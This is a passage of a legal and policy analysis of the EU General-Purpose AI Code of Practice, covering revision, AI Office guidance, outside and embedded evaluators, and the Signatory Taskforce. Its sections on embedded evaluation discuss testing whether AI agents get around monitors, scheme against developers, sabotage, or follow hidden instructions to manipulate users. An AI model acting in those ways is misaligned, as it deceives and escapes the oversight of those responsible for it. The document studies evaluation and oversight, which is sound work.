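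The timing is also awkward for models released before August 2025, whose providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. A company could finish applying the current Code to such a model just as the AI Office publishes a revised Code.

Even a four-month revision would be slower than the routes that leave the text unchanged. In the earlier example of the method with parallel copies, a company had to retest its model within about two months of the research paper, because better science had changed what the existing text required. Revision is better kept for changes that the existing text cannot accommodate.

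### Signing again

A revised Code would not automatically replace the one that companies have signed. The European Commission plans to share any update with signatories "for their consideration" and invite them to sign the updated version. The form that companies signed in 2025 refers to the Code as published on 10 July 2025. The Chapter's commitments and measures do not commit signatories to accepting later versions in advance.

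A company that ignores the invitation therefore keeps only its existing commitments. Signatories have already agreed, however, to follow AI Office guidance when they interpret the Chapter.

It is less clear whether a company could mix versions. If the AI Office revised all three chapters, a company might want to sign the new Copyright Chapter and keep the 2025 Safety and Security Chapter. The Commission has not published a rule against this, and it already accepts signatures for individual chapters, as it did with xAI. But it describes opting out only by chapter, so a company may not be able to choose between individual measures.

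### A company that rejects the new text

Suppose a revised Code adds automated AI research to the specified risks in early 2028. Most signatories accept the change, but one refuses because it does not want to define tiers for that risk. Neither the Act nor the Commission's answers cover this case.

The Commission's August 2025 adequacy assessment of the original Code has no expiry date. If the Commission leaves it in place, a company that refuses to sign the revised Code can presumably keep relying on the 2025 version, and the AI Office will have to supervise two groups of companies under different texts. That would be unfair to the companies that signed the revision, because they would have heavier duties than the one that refused.

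The Commission could instead find that the 2025 Code is no longer adequate. The company would then be in the same position as one that never signed. To avoid penalising companies that were still deciding, the Commission would need to set an end date for the old version. Article 56 does not mention such a date but does not seem to rule one out.

Some of the changes could still affect the company if it refused. If the other providers came to accept the new Code's testing methods as the best available, those methods would become best practice, and the company's existing commitment to the state of the art would require it to match or exceed them. Measure 2.1 would also require it to consider relevant information from the AI Office when it searched for risks, including the reasons for adding automated research to the list. Unlike the companies that signed, it could still conclude that the risk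 was not systemic for its own model.

Signatories' option to refuse a revision also gives them influence over its drafting. The Commission carried on in 2025 when Meta declined to sign, but losing OpenAI or Anthropic over a revision would be more serious, because the Code would cover fewer of the models it was written for. Knowing this, drafters may soften a new measure before anyone formally objects. They would have more leverage if the Commission announced beforehand that the old text would no longer be adequate.

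### Whether a revised Code needs a new assessment

Article 56(6) requires the Commission to assess codes of practice but does not mention revised ones. A substantive change almost certainly requires a new assessment, though correcting a wrong cross-reference should not. The Commission assessed a particular text in 2025, and recital 41 of the amending regulation ties reliance to codes "assessed as adequate". Without a new assessment, a company that followed only the revised text could not be sure that doing so counted.

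Companies can sign the code before it has been assessed. The AI Office asked for signatures on 17 July 2025, a week after the code was published and about two weeks before the assessment came out (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). That order worked because no obligations applied until 2 August. During a revision, the obligations would already apply, so a company that moved to the new text on the day of publication might briefly have no assessed code to rely on unless it also kept following the old one. Following both is easy if the new text only adds duties, but if it replaces one method with another, the company would do better to sign with effect from the date of the assessment.

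### An emergency update

The chairs wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately. Under the present arrangements, the AI Office could publish an update at once but could not make anyone follow it.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography on 5 December 2026. If the AI Office had responded two days later with a new measure requiring every signatory to test its models for the ability to find such weaknesses, companies willing to sign the measure could have done so that week. The others would have had the same commitments as before.

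The next version of the Code could change this with a clause in which signatories accept emergency updates in advance. The clause would probably need narrow limits, such as a defined trigger and an expiry date after a few months, because few companies would agree to obey any text the AI Office might write. Signatories could still withdraw from the Code at any time, including during an emergency, and the update would not yet have an adequacy assessment.

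Common rules under Article 56(9) would bind everyone, but they could not take effect immediately because the member states must vote on them before the Commission adopts them. EU law also has an urgent procedure, in which the Commission adopts an implementing act before the vote, but it is available only where the underlying law provides for it, and the AI Act refers only to the ordinary procedure.

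In an emergency, the Commission would do better to act against the model than to rewrite the Code. Article 93 of the Act lets it request that a provider reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These powers apply whether or not the provider has signed the Code, but the Commission would have to use them one provider at a time.

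## Commission guidelines and AI Office guidance

By issuing guidance, the AI Office can change what the Code requires of every signatory without redrafting it or collecting new signatures. In recital (i) of the European Commission's text of the Safety and Security Chapter, signatories accept that they must interpret the Chapter "in conjunction and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". Appendix 3.5, for example, calls for "adequately qualified" outside evaluators. If the Office publishes guidance on what that phrase means, signatories have already agreed to interpret it that way. An evaluator that was suitable for a company's 2026 model could then be unsuitable for its 2027 model, even though the wording of the appendix had not changed.

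### How far the recital reaches

"In accordance with" goes further than the duty in Measure 2.1 to consider what the AI Office publishes about new risks, because signatories have to adopt the Office's reading wherever the text allows it. The word "any" also covers guidance the Office had not yet written when the companies signed.

The recital, however, refers to guidance on the AI Act, not on the Code. This seldom matters, because most of the Chapter describes a way to carry out Article 55. But the rule on five random samples, for example, has no counterpart in the Act, so a company could argue that a statement about it falls outside the recital. Glossary terms also keep their glossary meanings, so the Office may explain a definition but may not replace it.

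A recital is also weaker than a commitment. In Nilsson (1998), the Court of Justice held that the preamble of an EU law has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. The Code is not a law, but a court would probably treat its recitals the same way. Guidance can therefore settle what an unclear measure means, but it can't override a measure whose meaning is clear.

The recital mentions only the AI Office, but guidelines from the Commission as a whole should count too. The Chapter's glossary adopts the definitions in Article 3 of the Act, and under that article a reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission.

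Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, never accepted the recital. They still have reason to read the guidance, because the Commission will apply its own view of Article 55 to them as well. In a dispute, Meta could argue for another reading directly, while a signatory would first have to explain why it was abandoning a rule of interpretation it had accepted.

### Guidelines, reports, answers and studies

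The Commission makes its views known in several forms, with very different procedures behind them.

| Form | Who writes it | How it comes about | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission | Consultation, then formal approval | Not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them |
| Workshop report | The AI Office | Invited experts comment on a proposal | The Office's current view |
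| Questions and answers | Commission staff | The Commission posts and edits them online | An explanation without a set procedure |
| Study | Researchers or a Commission department | A research project | Persuasive only |

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, covers Commitment 8, which requires signatories to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. Measure 8.1 divides this responsibility into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These correspond roughly to a supervising board, the managers who run the risky activity, the specialists who advise and check on them, and the auditors. The study interprets the measure much as a court would, from its ordinary wording, surrounding text and purpose. It then compares the measure with practice in other safety-critical industries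 and ends with priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

The checklist looks more like advice than official guidance, since the study sets out to answer a research question and makes recommendations. A signatory might still take it for official guidance, because the EU's Publications Office lists the study's only author as the Commission department that houses the AI Office. Vanschoren's study of benchmarks, by contrast, stated that it did not represent the Commission's position. Even if the checklist is only advice, a company that skips an item should be ready to explain why, because AI Office staff will probably consult it.

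Companies also learn what the Office thinks from the questions it asks. Mätzler, a lawyer, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler treats the requests as evidence of what the Office expects from providers. They may well be, but asking a question is different from explaining how the rules apply. If the Office asks how many people reviewed a set of test transcripts, it may consider the number important or may simply want to know it. A company that receives a request may also learn more about the Office's thinking than a rival that has the same duties but receives no request.

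### What the July 2025 guidelines settle

The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose AI models on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code, following a consultation that spring. On its page about the Code, the Commission says the guidelines complement it by explaining key concepts. They cover which models are general-purpose, when a model carries systemic risk, who counts as its provider and when open-source models are exempt from some duties.

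The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. They set a rough criterion, not found in the Act itself, that such a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, a company that uses 1.2 × 10^25 for further training would become a provider, and one that uses 0.8 × 10^25 would not.

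The guidelines also explain how to count training compute. A company might spend 8 × 10^24 operations on its main training run and another 3 × 10^24 on generating synthetic text to train on. The main run alone falls below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, but the guidelines also count the operations spent on synthetic text, which brings the total above it. The Act gives more support for this rule, because recital 111 mentions the generation of synthetic data.

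The experts who drafted the Safety and Security Chapter wanted the Commission to do more to keep the number of affected companies small. In their July 2025 statement, they asked for a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk and for enforcement priorities that limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier. The Commission could do much of this through guidance, but it can change the 10^25 threshold only through a delegated act, binding legislation that Parliament and the member states can block.

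Because the guidelines are about scope, they leave testing methods to the Code. A company can learn from them whether it has to evaluate its model for systemic risk, but not how many attempts or which tools to give the model, or whom to hire as an outside tester.

Article 96 of the Act governs updates to the guidelines. The Commission must update them when it considers this necessary, either on its own initiative or at the request of the member states or the AI Office, and no fixed interval applies. Even a small update could give a company new duties without any change to the Act or the Code. If the Commission lowered the criterion for modifications from a third to a fifth, the company in the example that spent 0.8 × 10^25 operations would become a provider with all the duties in Article 55.

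### Who may test a company's models

The first guidance on testing covers who does it. Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators must test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the company's own staff. A company is exempt if the model is no riskier than a reference model it has already assessed. It is also exempt if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone suitable. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

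To be adequately qualified, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of running evaluations and proper information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets their work gives them access to. Under the glossary's separate criteria for independence, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and must otherwise be free from its control in reaching conclusions. Contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies must also be in place.

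These rules are clear at the extremes. A firm that earns 70% of its income from one AI company depends on it financially, and a university laboratory that charges the company only for expenses does not. But many evaluators are small organisations with few possible clients. If one earns a quarter of its income from the company whose model it is testing, it is unclear from the text whether it counts as financially dependent.

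The AI Office took up such questions in June 2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to help develop "robust requirements" for outside evaluators and gave them nine days to apply. It explicitly excluded from its scope the Scientific Panel and the experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations, so the work covers only evaluators that companies hire.

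The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended the online workshop on 15 July. The Office presented a proposal there for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes qualification as knowledge of the risk and skill in evaluation, and independence as freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The scoring is new, but both criteria closely follow the Chapter.

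The participants were broadly positive but had questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence, where the Chapter is least precise. The Office replied at the workshop and in a written report on 21 October. It said the report gives its current views, which may change as AI evaluation develops.

The AI Office said it aimed to develop and communicate "(parts of)" a scoring system. If it withholds some of the criteria, a company choosing an evaluator will still have to guess part of the result.

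Scores suit evaluators' qualifications better than their independence, because expertise varies by degree and the Chapter requires only an adequate level. The glossary, however, rules out any dependence, and Appendix 3.5 requires evaluators to be both qualified and independent. A scoring system that let expertise offset a financial tie would therefore conflict with the text. Setting a separate pass mark for each criterion would avoid this.

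A high pass mark could also reduce outside testing. If only three organisations qualified to test for CBRN risks and all three were busy, a company could run its public call, find nobody and rely on the exemption. The Office would then get no outside evaluation, even though a team with a minor and well-documented conflict of interest might have done a competent one.

### The problem of future access

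The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has already written an independence standard, AEF-1, which METR and others have adopted. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is full of loopholes. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid control by one. It is lenient about ties through family, friends and colleagues, and an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

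The AI Office could close most of these gaps without going beyond the Chapter, because a conflict-of-interest policy that ignored a pending job offer would hardly be "suitable". Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address. An evaluator that wants a company to invite it back has a reason to judge the company leniently, even if a charity pays all its salaries. Because there are only a few frontier companies, nearly every experienced evaluator is in this position. If the Office treated the need for access as operational dependence, it would exclude most of the people able to do the work.

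A contract could reduce the problem by guaranteeing the evaluator access to several successive models, whatever it finds. The glossary already mentions contractual safeguards, so the Office could reasonably rate an evaluator with such a contract more highly. The Office could not easily require the company to offer one, because Appendix 3.5 covers one model's evaluations at a time.

The October report also leaves open how to treat evaluations that were already under way. A company may have hired an evaluator in September for a December release, then discovered that the evaluator would score badly on financial independence. Recital (i) makes no exception for work in progress, though it would be harsh to treat tests that finished before 21 October as worthless, since the company could not have known the Office's view. A sensible company would describe the weakness in its Model Report, widen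 its safety margin and choose a different evaluator for its next model.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation, a method the Code does not name, would require much more of a provider. The AI Office defines it as giving qualified outside evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. Ordinary outside evaluators mostly send test questions to a nearly finished model through an interface, shortly before its release.

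Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out that tests of the final model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst loss-of-control risks may also appear while a company uses a model internally. Many risks depend as much on the company as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model and how staff respond to an alarm.

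METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper led by researchers at GovAI, describes how one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The work uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Because they were not in the model, prompting the finished model from outside could not have revealed them.

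In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or view the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they delegated a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigation was useful, but it was hardly an embedded evaluation in the AI Office's sense, because six days is not an extended period and employees would have had better access.

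### Three proposals

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators begin with a company's own use of AI. The evaluators would check whether the company's monitors detect harmful behaviour by AI agents and whether anyone acts on the warnings. They would also test whether agents can get around their restrictions, and look for deception and similar behaviour throughout a model's life. Their access would match that of employees who do comparable work, and the company would have to give reasons for any refusal.

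The assessment would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information from a report but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether anything missing affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body. If that failed, they would go to a government body as the practice matures.

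Over 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which puts more weight on protecting evaluators. It calls on companies to admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with one another. It also says that no payment should depend on the findings, and that evaluators should have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues even if they embarrass their host. Continued funding would answer part of Bak-Coleman's objection, though it does not guarantee that the company will invite the evaluators back.

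Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has a narrower aim. The evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, concentrating on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. If a company claims that its monitors catch 95% of sabotage attempts, the evaluators can stage 200 attempts and count how many are caught. This gives a clear result, but the evaluators have little to test if the company makes few claims. The broader access that GovAI proposes is better suited to finding problems that nobody thought to make a claim about.

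Companies have reason to hesitate before letting outside evaluators work on site, because the evaluators will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and may find something that leads to a lawsuit or a scandal. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before they join a competitor. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already operate with inspectors on site, so these risks are probably manageable.

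The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these agreements. Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

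Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research's reference to "scoped rules of access" supports this argument. If the AI Office asks a signatory for an embedded evaluation, it will need to decide whether an arrangement like this counts as one.

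### Whether the Chapter has room for it

The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 announced an online workshop for January 2027 on using embedded evaluations to assess systemic risks. It named the letter from the AI Evaluator Forum and Apollo Research's principles as examples of what a proposal could cover. The AI Office wants to know what extra qualifications embedded evaluators need, whether to rank them in public tiers and who would do the ranking. It also asks how long they should stay, what records they should see, who settles disputes about the scope of their work, and when a company may delay or redact their findings. Participants will exchange views on the current "state of the art" in embedded evaluation, which signatories may then have to match.

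Parts of the Chapter would accommodate it well. Appendix 3.3 requires companies to test whether their safeguards work, and monitoring AI agents is a safeguard. Appendix 3.4 requires companies to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including its internal workings where appropriate, and information "including" training data and past test results. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum set of items that indicates further ones. The Office could therefore say that, for some risks, the necessary information includes incident records and logs of internal use.

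Charnock and colleagues' recommendation fits the Chapter less well on duration, because a team that stays all year goes well beyond what the Chapter requires. Appendix 3 sets out the evaluations that a company must carry out during a full assessment, which takes place before release and again when certain events require it. Between full assessments, the Chapter requires only lighter tests, which need not follow Appendix 3.

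Protection for publishing findings is also weak. When outside researchers study a model after its release, Measure 3.5 normally prevents the company from blocking or delaying publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Appendix 3.5 contains no such protection for evaluators the company hires before release. The Office might recommend the same 30-day limit for embedded evaluators, but that rule was written for outside research after release.

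### When an interpretation becomes a new duty

In France v Commission (1993), the Court of Justice annulled a Commission "communication" because it created a new obligation instead of explaining an existing one. A directive already required member states to supply financial information about public companies when the Commission asked for it. The communication then required them to send the data on large manufacturers every year.

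A reasonable test of whether guidance only interprets the Code is whether a signatory could already have been in breach before the guidance appeared. A company that provided 70% of its evaluator's income would have been in breach from the start. If the Office announced that any share above 20% counts as dependence, it would be putting a new number on something the glossary already prohibits. Like the one-third criterion in the 2025 guidelines, that threshold would still be an interpretation, provided that a company could show that its own case was different.

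An official list of evaluators would, however, create a new rule if companies could hire only from it. No signatory could have breached that rule earlier, because there was no list and Appendix 3.5 lets the company make the first judgement of who is qualified. The Office could lawfully achieve nearly the same result by announcing that it will accept any evaluator with a high score and look more closely at the rest.

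A duty to host embedded evaluators all year would also fail the test, because the Chapter requires outside evaluation only as part of a full assessment. The Office could instead state that, for loss-of-control risks from internal use, querying the finished model through an interface no longer counts as a state-of-the-art evaluation. That would pass the test, since Measure 3.2 has always required evaluations to be state of the art. It would also come close to requiring embedding, because Appendix 3.5 applies the same standard to outside evaluators, who could hardly meet it without entering the company's systems.

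Signatories accepted a standard that changes with the science, as well as AI Office guidance on how to interpret it. A company might still object, with some force, that nobody who signed in 2025 expected to give outsiders free access to its offices. A better defence would be that the science is not yet ready. Two short assessments, one of them with poor access, are thin evidence that the method works reliably. Appendix 3.1 also requires results that others can reproduce, which is hard when testing a live company whose systems change every week. This defence may be much weaker by the end of 2027, after the OpenAI pilots and perhaps others.

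Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that providers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Since signatories must already explain their choice of method to the AI Office on request, the Office could ask for those explanations in a common format. Making companies publish them would be harder, because Measure 10.2 requires a public summary only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

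Martino Lena also mentions a proposal from Hungary to place EU safety teams inside frontier companies. The Code cannot be interpreted to provide for this. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate particular models itself, but a permanent team would probably need new legislation.

Article 92 also provides for binding rules on how the Commission conducts these evaluations. *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, May 2025) reported that a workshop of outside evaluators would feed into an implementing act on model evaluations. Such an act goes through a committee of member states and becomes law once the Commission adopts it. The October 2026 report also grew out of workshops with evaluators, but it is not law.

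### Whether guidance is worth the loss of formality

The AI Office's record so far gives less support than one might expect to the usual argument for guidance, which is speed. The October report came 131 days after the June call, and a small revision of the Code might take about four months. If the report on embedded evaluation takes as long to follow its workshop as the first report did, it will appear between early April and early May 2027, more than a year after METR's first pilot.

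Guidance saves more time afterwards, because it applies to all signatories as soon as the Office publishes it, with no new assessment or signatures. The Office can also correct a mistake in its guidance without reopening the rest of the Chapter.

Expertise is a second advantage, at least in principle, because the Office can consult different specialists on each topic. The drafters of the Chapter, who had asked for such guidance, doubted that the Office had enough staff. They observed in their statement that it was nobody's job to monitor the frontier of AI development, and recommended a foresight unit and an AI safety unit of 100 people. Stan's report put the enforcement team at 36 people when the Commission's powers began in August 2026, and they also have to read Model Reports and follow up on that summer's incidents.

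Critics can fairly say that fewer people are being consulted than before. Over 1,400 people helped draft the Code, while experts from only 19 organisations discussed the scoring of evaluators. The Office chose these experts largely for their experience in evaluating models, so many of them probably had an interest in criteria that their own organisations would meet. For January, it particularly welcomes proposals from people who have conducted embedded evaluations or soon will. That preference makes more sense for technical questions about access than for deciding who counts as independent, because Bak-Coleman's complaint is that evaluators are too forgiving of ties like their own. The procedure for January is somewhat better, because the Office will draw on providers' views and let participants comment on a joint document beforehand. Consulting academics who study conflicts of interest in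 medicine or auditing would help more.

Guidance has practical effects even though it is not binding. A company that ignores it risks an investigation in which it must defend an interpretation it had agreed not to use. Guidance also restrains the Commission. Under the Dansk Rørindustri judgment, the Commission would need good reasons to punish a company for doing what the Commission's published rules recommended. But this protection is weaker for a document that the Office describes as its current views, subject to change, than it is for formal guidelines. A company about to sign a two-year contract with an evaluator would therefore have good reason to ask for a firmer commitment.

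Challenging guidance in court is difficult. In Fédération bancaire française, a 2021 case on guidelines from the European Banking Authority, the Court of Justice held that nobody could bring a direct action to annul guidelines without binding effect, although it could still examine their validity when a national court asked. Disputes over the rules on general-purpose models will rarely reach a national court, because the Commission alone enforces them. A company that thinks the guidance creates a new duty may therefore have to disregard it, wait for a fine and contest the fine before the EU courts, which have full power to cancel or reduce it. A civil society group that thinks the guidance is too lenient will not have that option, because the Commission will not fine it.

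## The Signatory Taskforce

Companies that have signed the Code also have a standing group, the Signatory Taskforce, where they discuss how to apply it. They set it up at a meeting on 30 January 2026. The AI Office chairs the group and announced it on 2 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The European Commission says the group's purpose is "a coherent application of the Code". Two companies can read Appendix 3.2 in good faith and still test differently. One might test its programming model on hour-long tasks because most customers use it for those, while the other uses weekend-long tasks because a few customers do. In the Taskforce they can discover the difference, and the AI Office can tell them which reading it prefers, before either submits a Model Report.

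### Members and rules

*EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that joining the taskforce is optional and that most signatories have joined. The members therefore probably include some companies that have no model with systemic risk and no duties under the Safety and Security Chapter. A handbook called the Vademecum contains the rules of procedure and the list of members.

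The AI Office must convene the group at least once a year, and can do so on its own initiative or at the members' request. The group had held its fourth meeting by 17 July 2026. The AI Office registers the meetings and publishes high-level summaries that leave out commercially confidential information, so outsiders can learn what the members discussed but not necessarily who disagreed or why.

Members may exchange views on the Code's commitments, discuss new research, hear from third parties and comment on guidance documents. Their comments do not replace the AI Office's public consultations. The Taskforce can't amend the Code, issue guidance or declare that a company complies with the AI Act.

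The Signatory Taskforce is modelled on the Permanent Task-force under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which has a broader role that includes reviewing and adapting that code's commitments as technology changes. Fact-checkers and civil society groups can also sign the disinformation code, so they sit on its task-force alongside online platforms. The broader role has not led to rapid revision. When the disinformation code became part of the Digital Services Act framework in 2025, its text was the same as in 2022, apart from technical amendments and small changes to the preamble. Giving the Signatory Taskforce a similar role might therefore not speed up revision much.

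### Pooled forecasts of higher risk tiers

On 27 March 2026, the Taskforce discussed two parts of the Safety and Security Chapter. The first was forecasting. Measure 1.1 requires each company to estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also take account of aggregate forecasts and surveys that it produces with other providers.

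Members discussed how such a survey could work. About twice a year, each provider would answer a set of questions, and the organisers would pool the answers and remove the companies' names.

Suppose a company predicts in its Framework that it will reach its next cyber tier in 18 months, but the median forecast in the pool is eight months. The company may keep its own estimate, but the AI Office now has an obvious reason to ask what makes this company different. If the company has no good answer, it will have to prepare that tier's safeguards and look for outside evaluators sooner. Measure 1.1 already requires the company to justify its forecast, and the pool would make a weak justification easier to spot.

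The questions would be hard to write because each company defines its own tiers. If one company's next tier begins at 12 successful attacks out of 20 and another's at 18, an average of their forecast dates would mean very little. The questions would have to use common milestones, such as the first model that can break into a company network of a given size without human help. Companies that forecast the same milestones twice a year might eventually build their tiers around them, which would make the tiers easier to compare.

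The accuracy of the answers is also uncertain. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events and gave a presentation to the Taskforce, reported that most of the biosecurity experts it surveyed expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030. Further testing suggested that a model had already done so by April 2025. Company staff know more about their own unreleased models than those experts did, but they also have a reason to predict late dates, which attract less scrutiny. Repeated rounds would help, because after two years the organisers would have about four sets of predictions to compare with events. If the pooled predictions had usually been six months late, companies could correct for that.

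### Forecasts and competition law

A company that forecasts when its models will reach a higher tier reveals something about its future products. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition. In T-Mobile Netherlands (2009), the Court of Justice held that even a single meeting at which competitors exchange information can infringe Article 101. The AI Office's presence does not exempt the companies from this prohibition. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a copy of the Chapter, includes a recital on cooperation under which signatories must comply with "applicable Union law" when they share information.

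Pooling reduces the danger, but much less when few companies take part. If three companies answer and the published average is 12 months, a company that answered 6 can work out that the other two average 15. With ten companies, it could work out only the average of the other nine, which reveals little about any one of them. Few providers have systemic-risk duties, and not all of those have signed. The organisers could set a minimum number of answers, publish a broad range instead of an average, and ask about the industry's progress as well as each company's own. An independent body could collect the answers so that no competitor saw them.

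The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision on the exercise. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, does not mention forecasting in either of its accounts of the July meeting. Until the AI Office decides, each company must still make its own estimate under Measure 1.1.

### Where people meet a manipulative model

The second topic in March was harmful manipulation. Members discussed scenarios grouped by where a person encounters the model. The person might talk to the provider's own chatbot, use another company's product that runs on the model, or read social media posts without knowing that a model wrote them.

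Each setting calls for a different test. For a chatbot, testers could measure whether people's beliefs shift over weeks of conversation. For a shopping or news assistant built by another company, they could check whether the model follows hidden instructions to steer users. For social media, they could have the model run hundreds of fake accounts and see whether readers change their minds or notice the deception. Safeguards differ too, because a provider can monitor conversations in its own chatbot but may never see where someone posts the model's text.

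A company that had tested only its chatbot would find it hard to ignore the other settings once its competitors had discussed them with the AI Office. It would have to justify leaving them out if the AI Office asked. A shared set of scenarios could help a great deal in evaluating manipulation, because it would give companies whose methods are still exploratory a starting point.

A shared list of scenarios could also give companies a reason to stop looking for others. A list from March 2026 might omit the case where an assistant negotiates with other assistants for its user and they manipulate it, so a company could work through the whole list and still miss that case. Shared scenarios should therefore be a minimum, and each company should add others that suit its model.

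Independent researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI models, gave presentations at the March meeting. But guests lack the regular access that members have, and they may never learn how members used their advice or get a chance to object to the result.

Other experts advise the Commission separately. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, the forum has 174 members from civil society, academia and industry, chosen from more than 700 applicants. They give opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks. The AI Office could also ask the Scientific Panel, which is smaller and more specialised, to review the Taskforce's scenarios before treating them as a good set. This would take a few weeks and would answer much of the objection about access without letting outsiders into meetings where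 companies discuss confidential tests.

### Usage data and reckless competitors

The Taskforce returned to the Safety and Security Chapter on 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office presented ways to draw on data about how people use a model after release. Such data can complement pre-release tests.

For example, a company might assume that customers leave its programming model unattended for an hour at most, then find from its usage records that one customer in fifty leaves it running for three days. The expected context of use has changed, so the company's next evaluation needs longer tasks. The Chapter already requires monitoring after release and lists privacy-preserving logging among the possible methods. If the AI Office persuades every large provider to analyse its logs this way, a company that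 relies only on user complaints will look increasingly out of date.

Members also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes these as covering situations in which a provider might change its safety approach because competitors are releasing capable but potentially unsafe models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contained such a clause. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

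The argument for these clauses is that withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Under the Chapter, the test is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and a company could say that a danger already posed by a rival's model does not stem from its own. This argument is most plausible for misuse and much weaker for loss of control, because every additional model that escapes its developers' control does its own damage. The clauses could also weaken safety step by step, if one company relaxes a safeguard because of its rival and the rival then cites that change to justify relaxing another.

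The AI Office told members that companies should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Chapter does not expressly say this. A remark at a meeting is probably too informal to count as the "guidance" that signatories have agreed to follow, but companies now know that the AI Office would object if they relied on such a clause for an ordinary product launch.

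### When a shared method becomes the standard

Because best practice depends on what providers accept, Taskforce discussion can also affect companies' duties when the AI Office expresses no view. Suppose members compare their cyber tests, find that one company's test catches far more than the others, and all adopt it within six months. That test is now best practice, even without a vote, and a company that still uses a weaker one has to justify departing from what the rest of the industry uses.

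A member that disagrees with the shared method can use another if it can show that the alternative meets the Chapter's standards, and the industry can drop the shared method as soon as someone finds a better one. If it were instead a rule in Appendix 3, signatories would have to use it until a formal revision removed it.

The Taskforce also cannot create best practice alone. The glossary's definition refers to providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they have signed the Code, so Meta's methods count and those of a signatory without such a model do not. If the Taskforce agreed on a test that Meta and several Chinese developers considered poor, it would be doubtful whether "providers" had accepted it.

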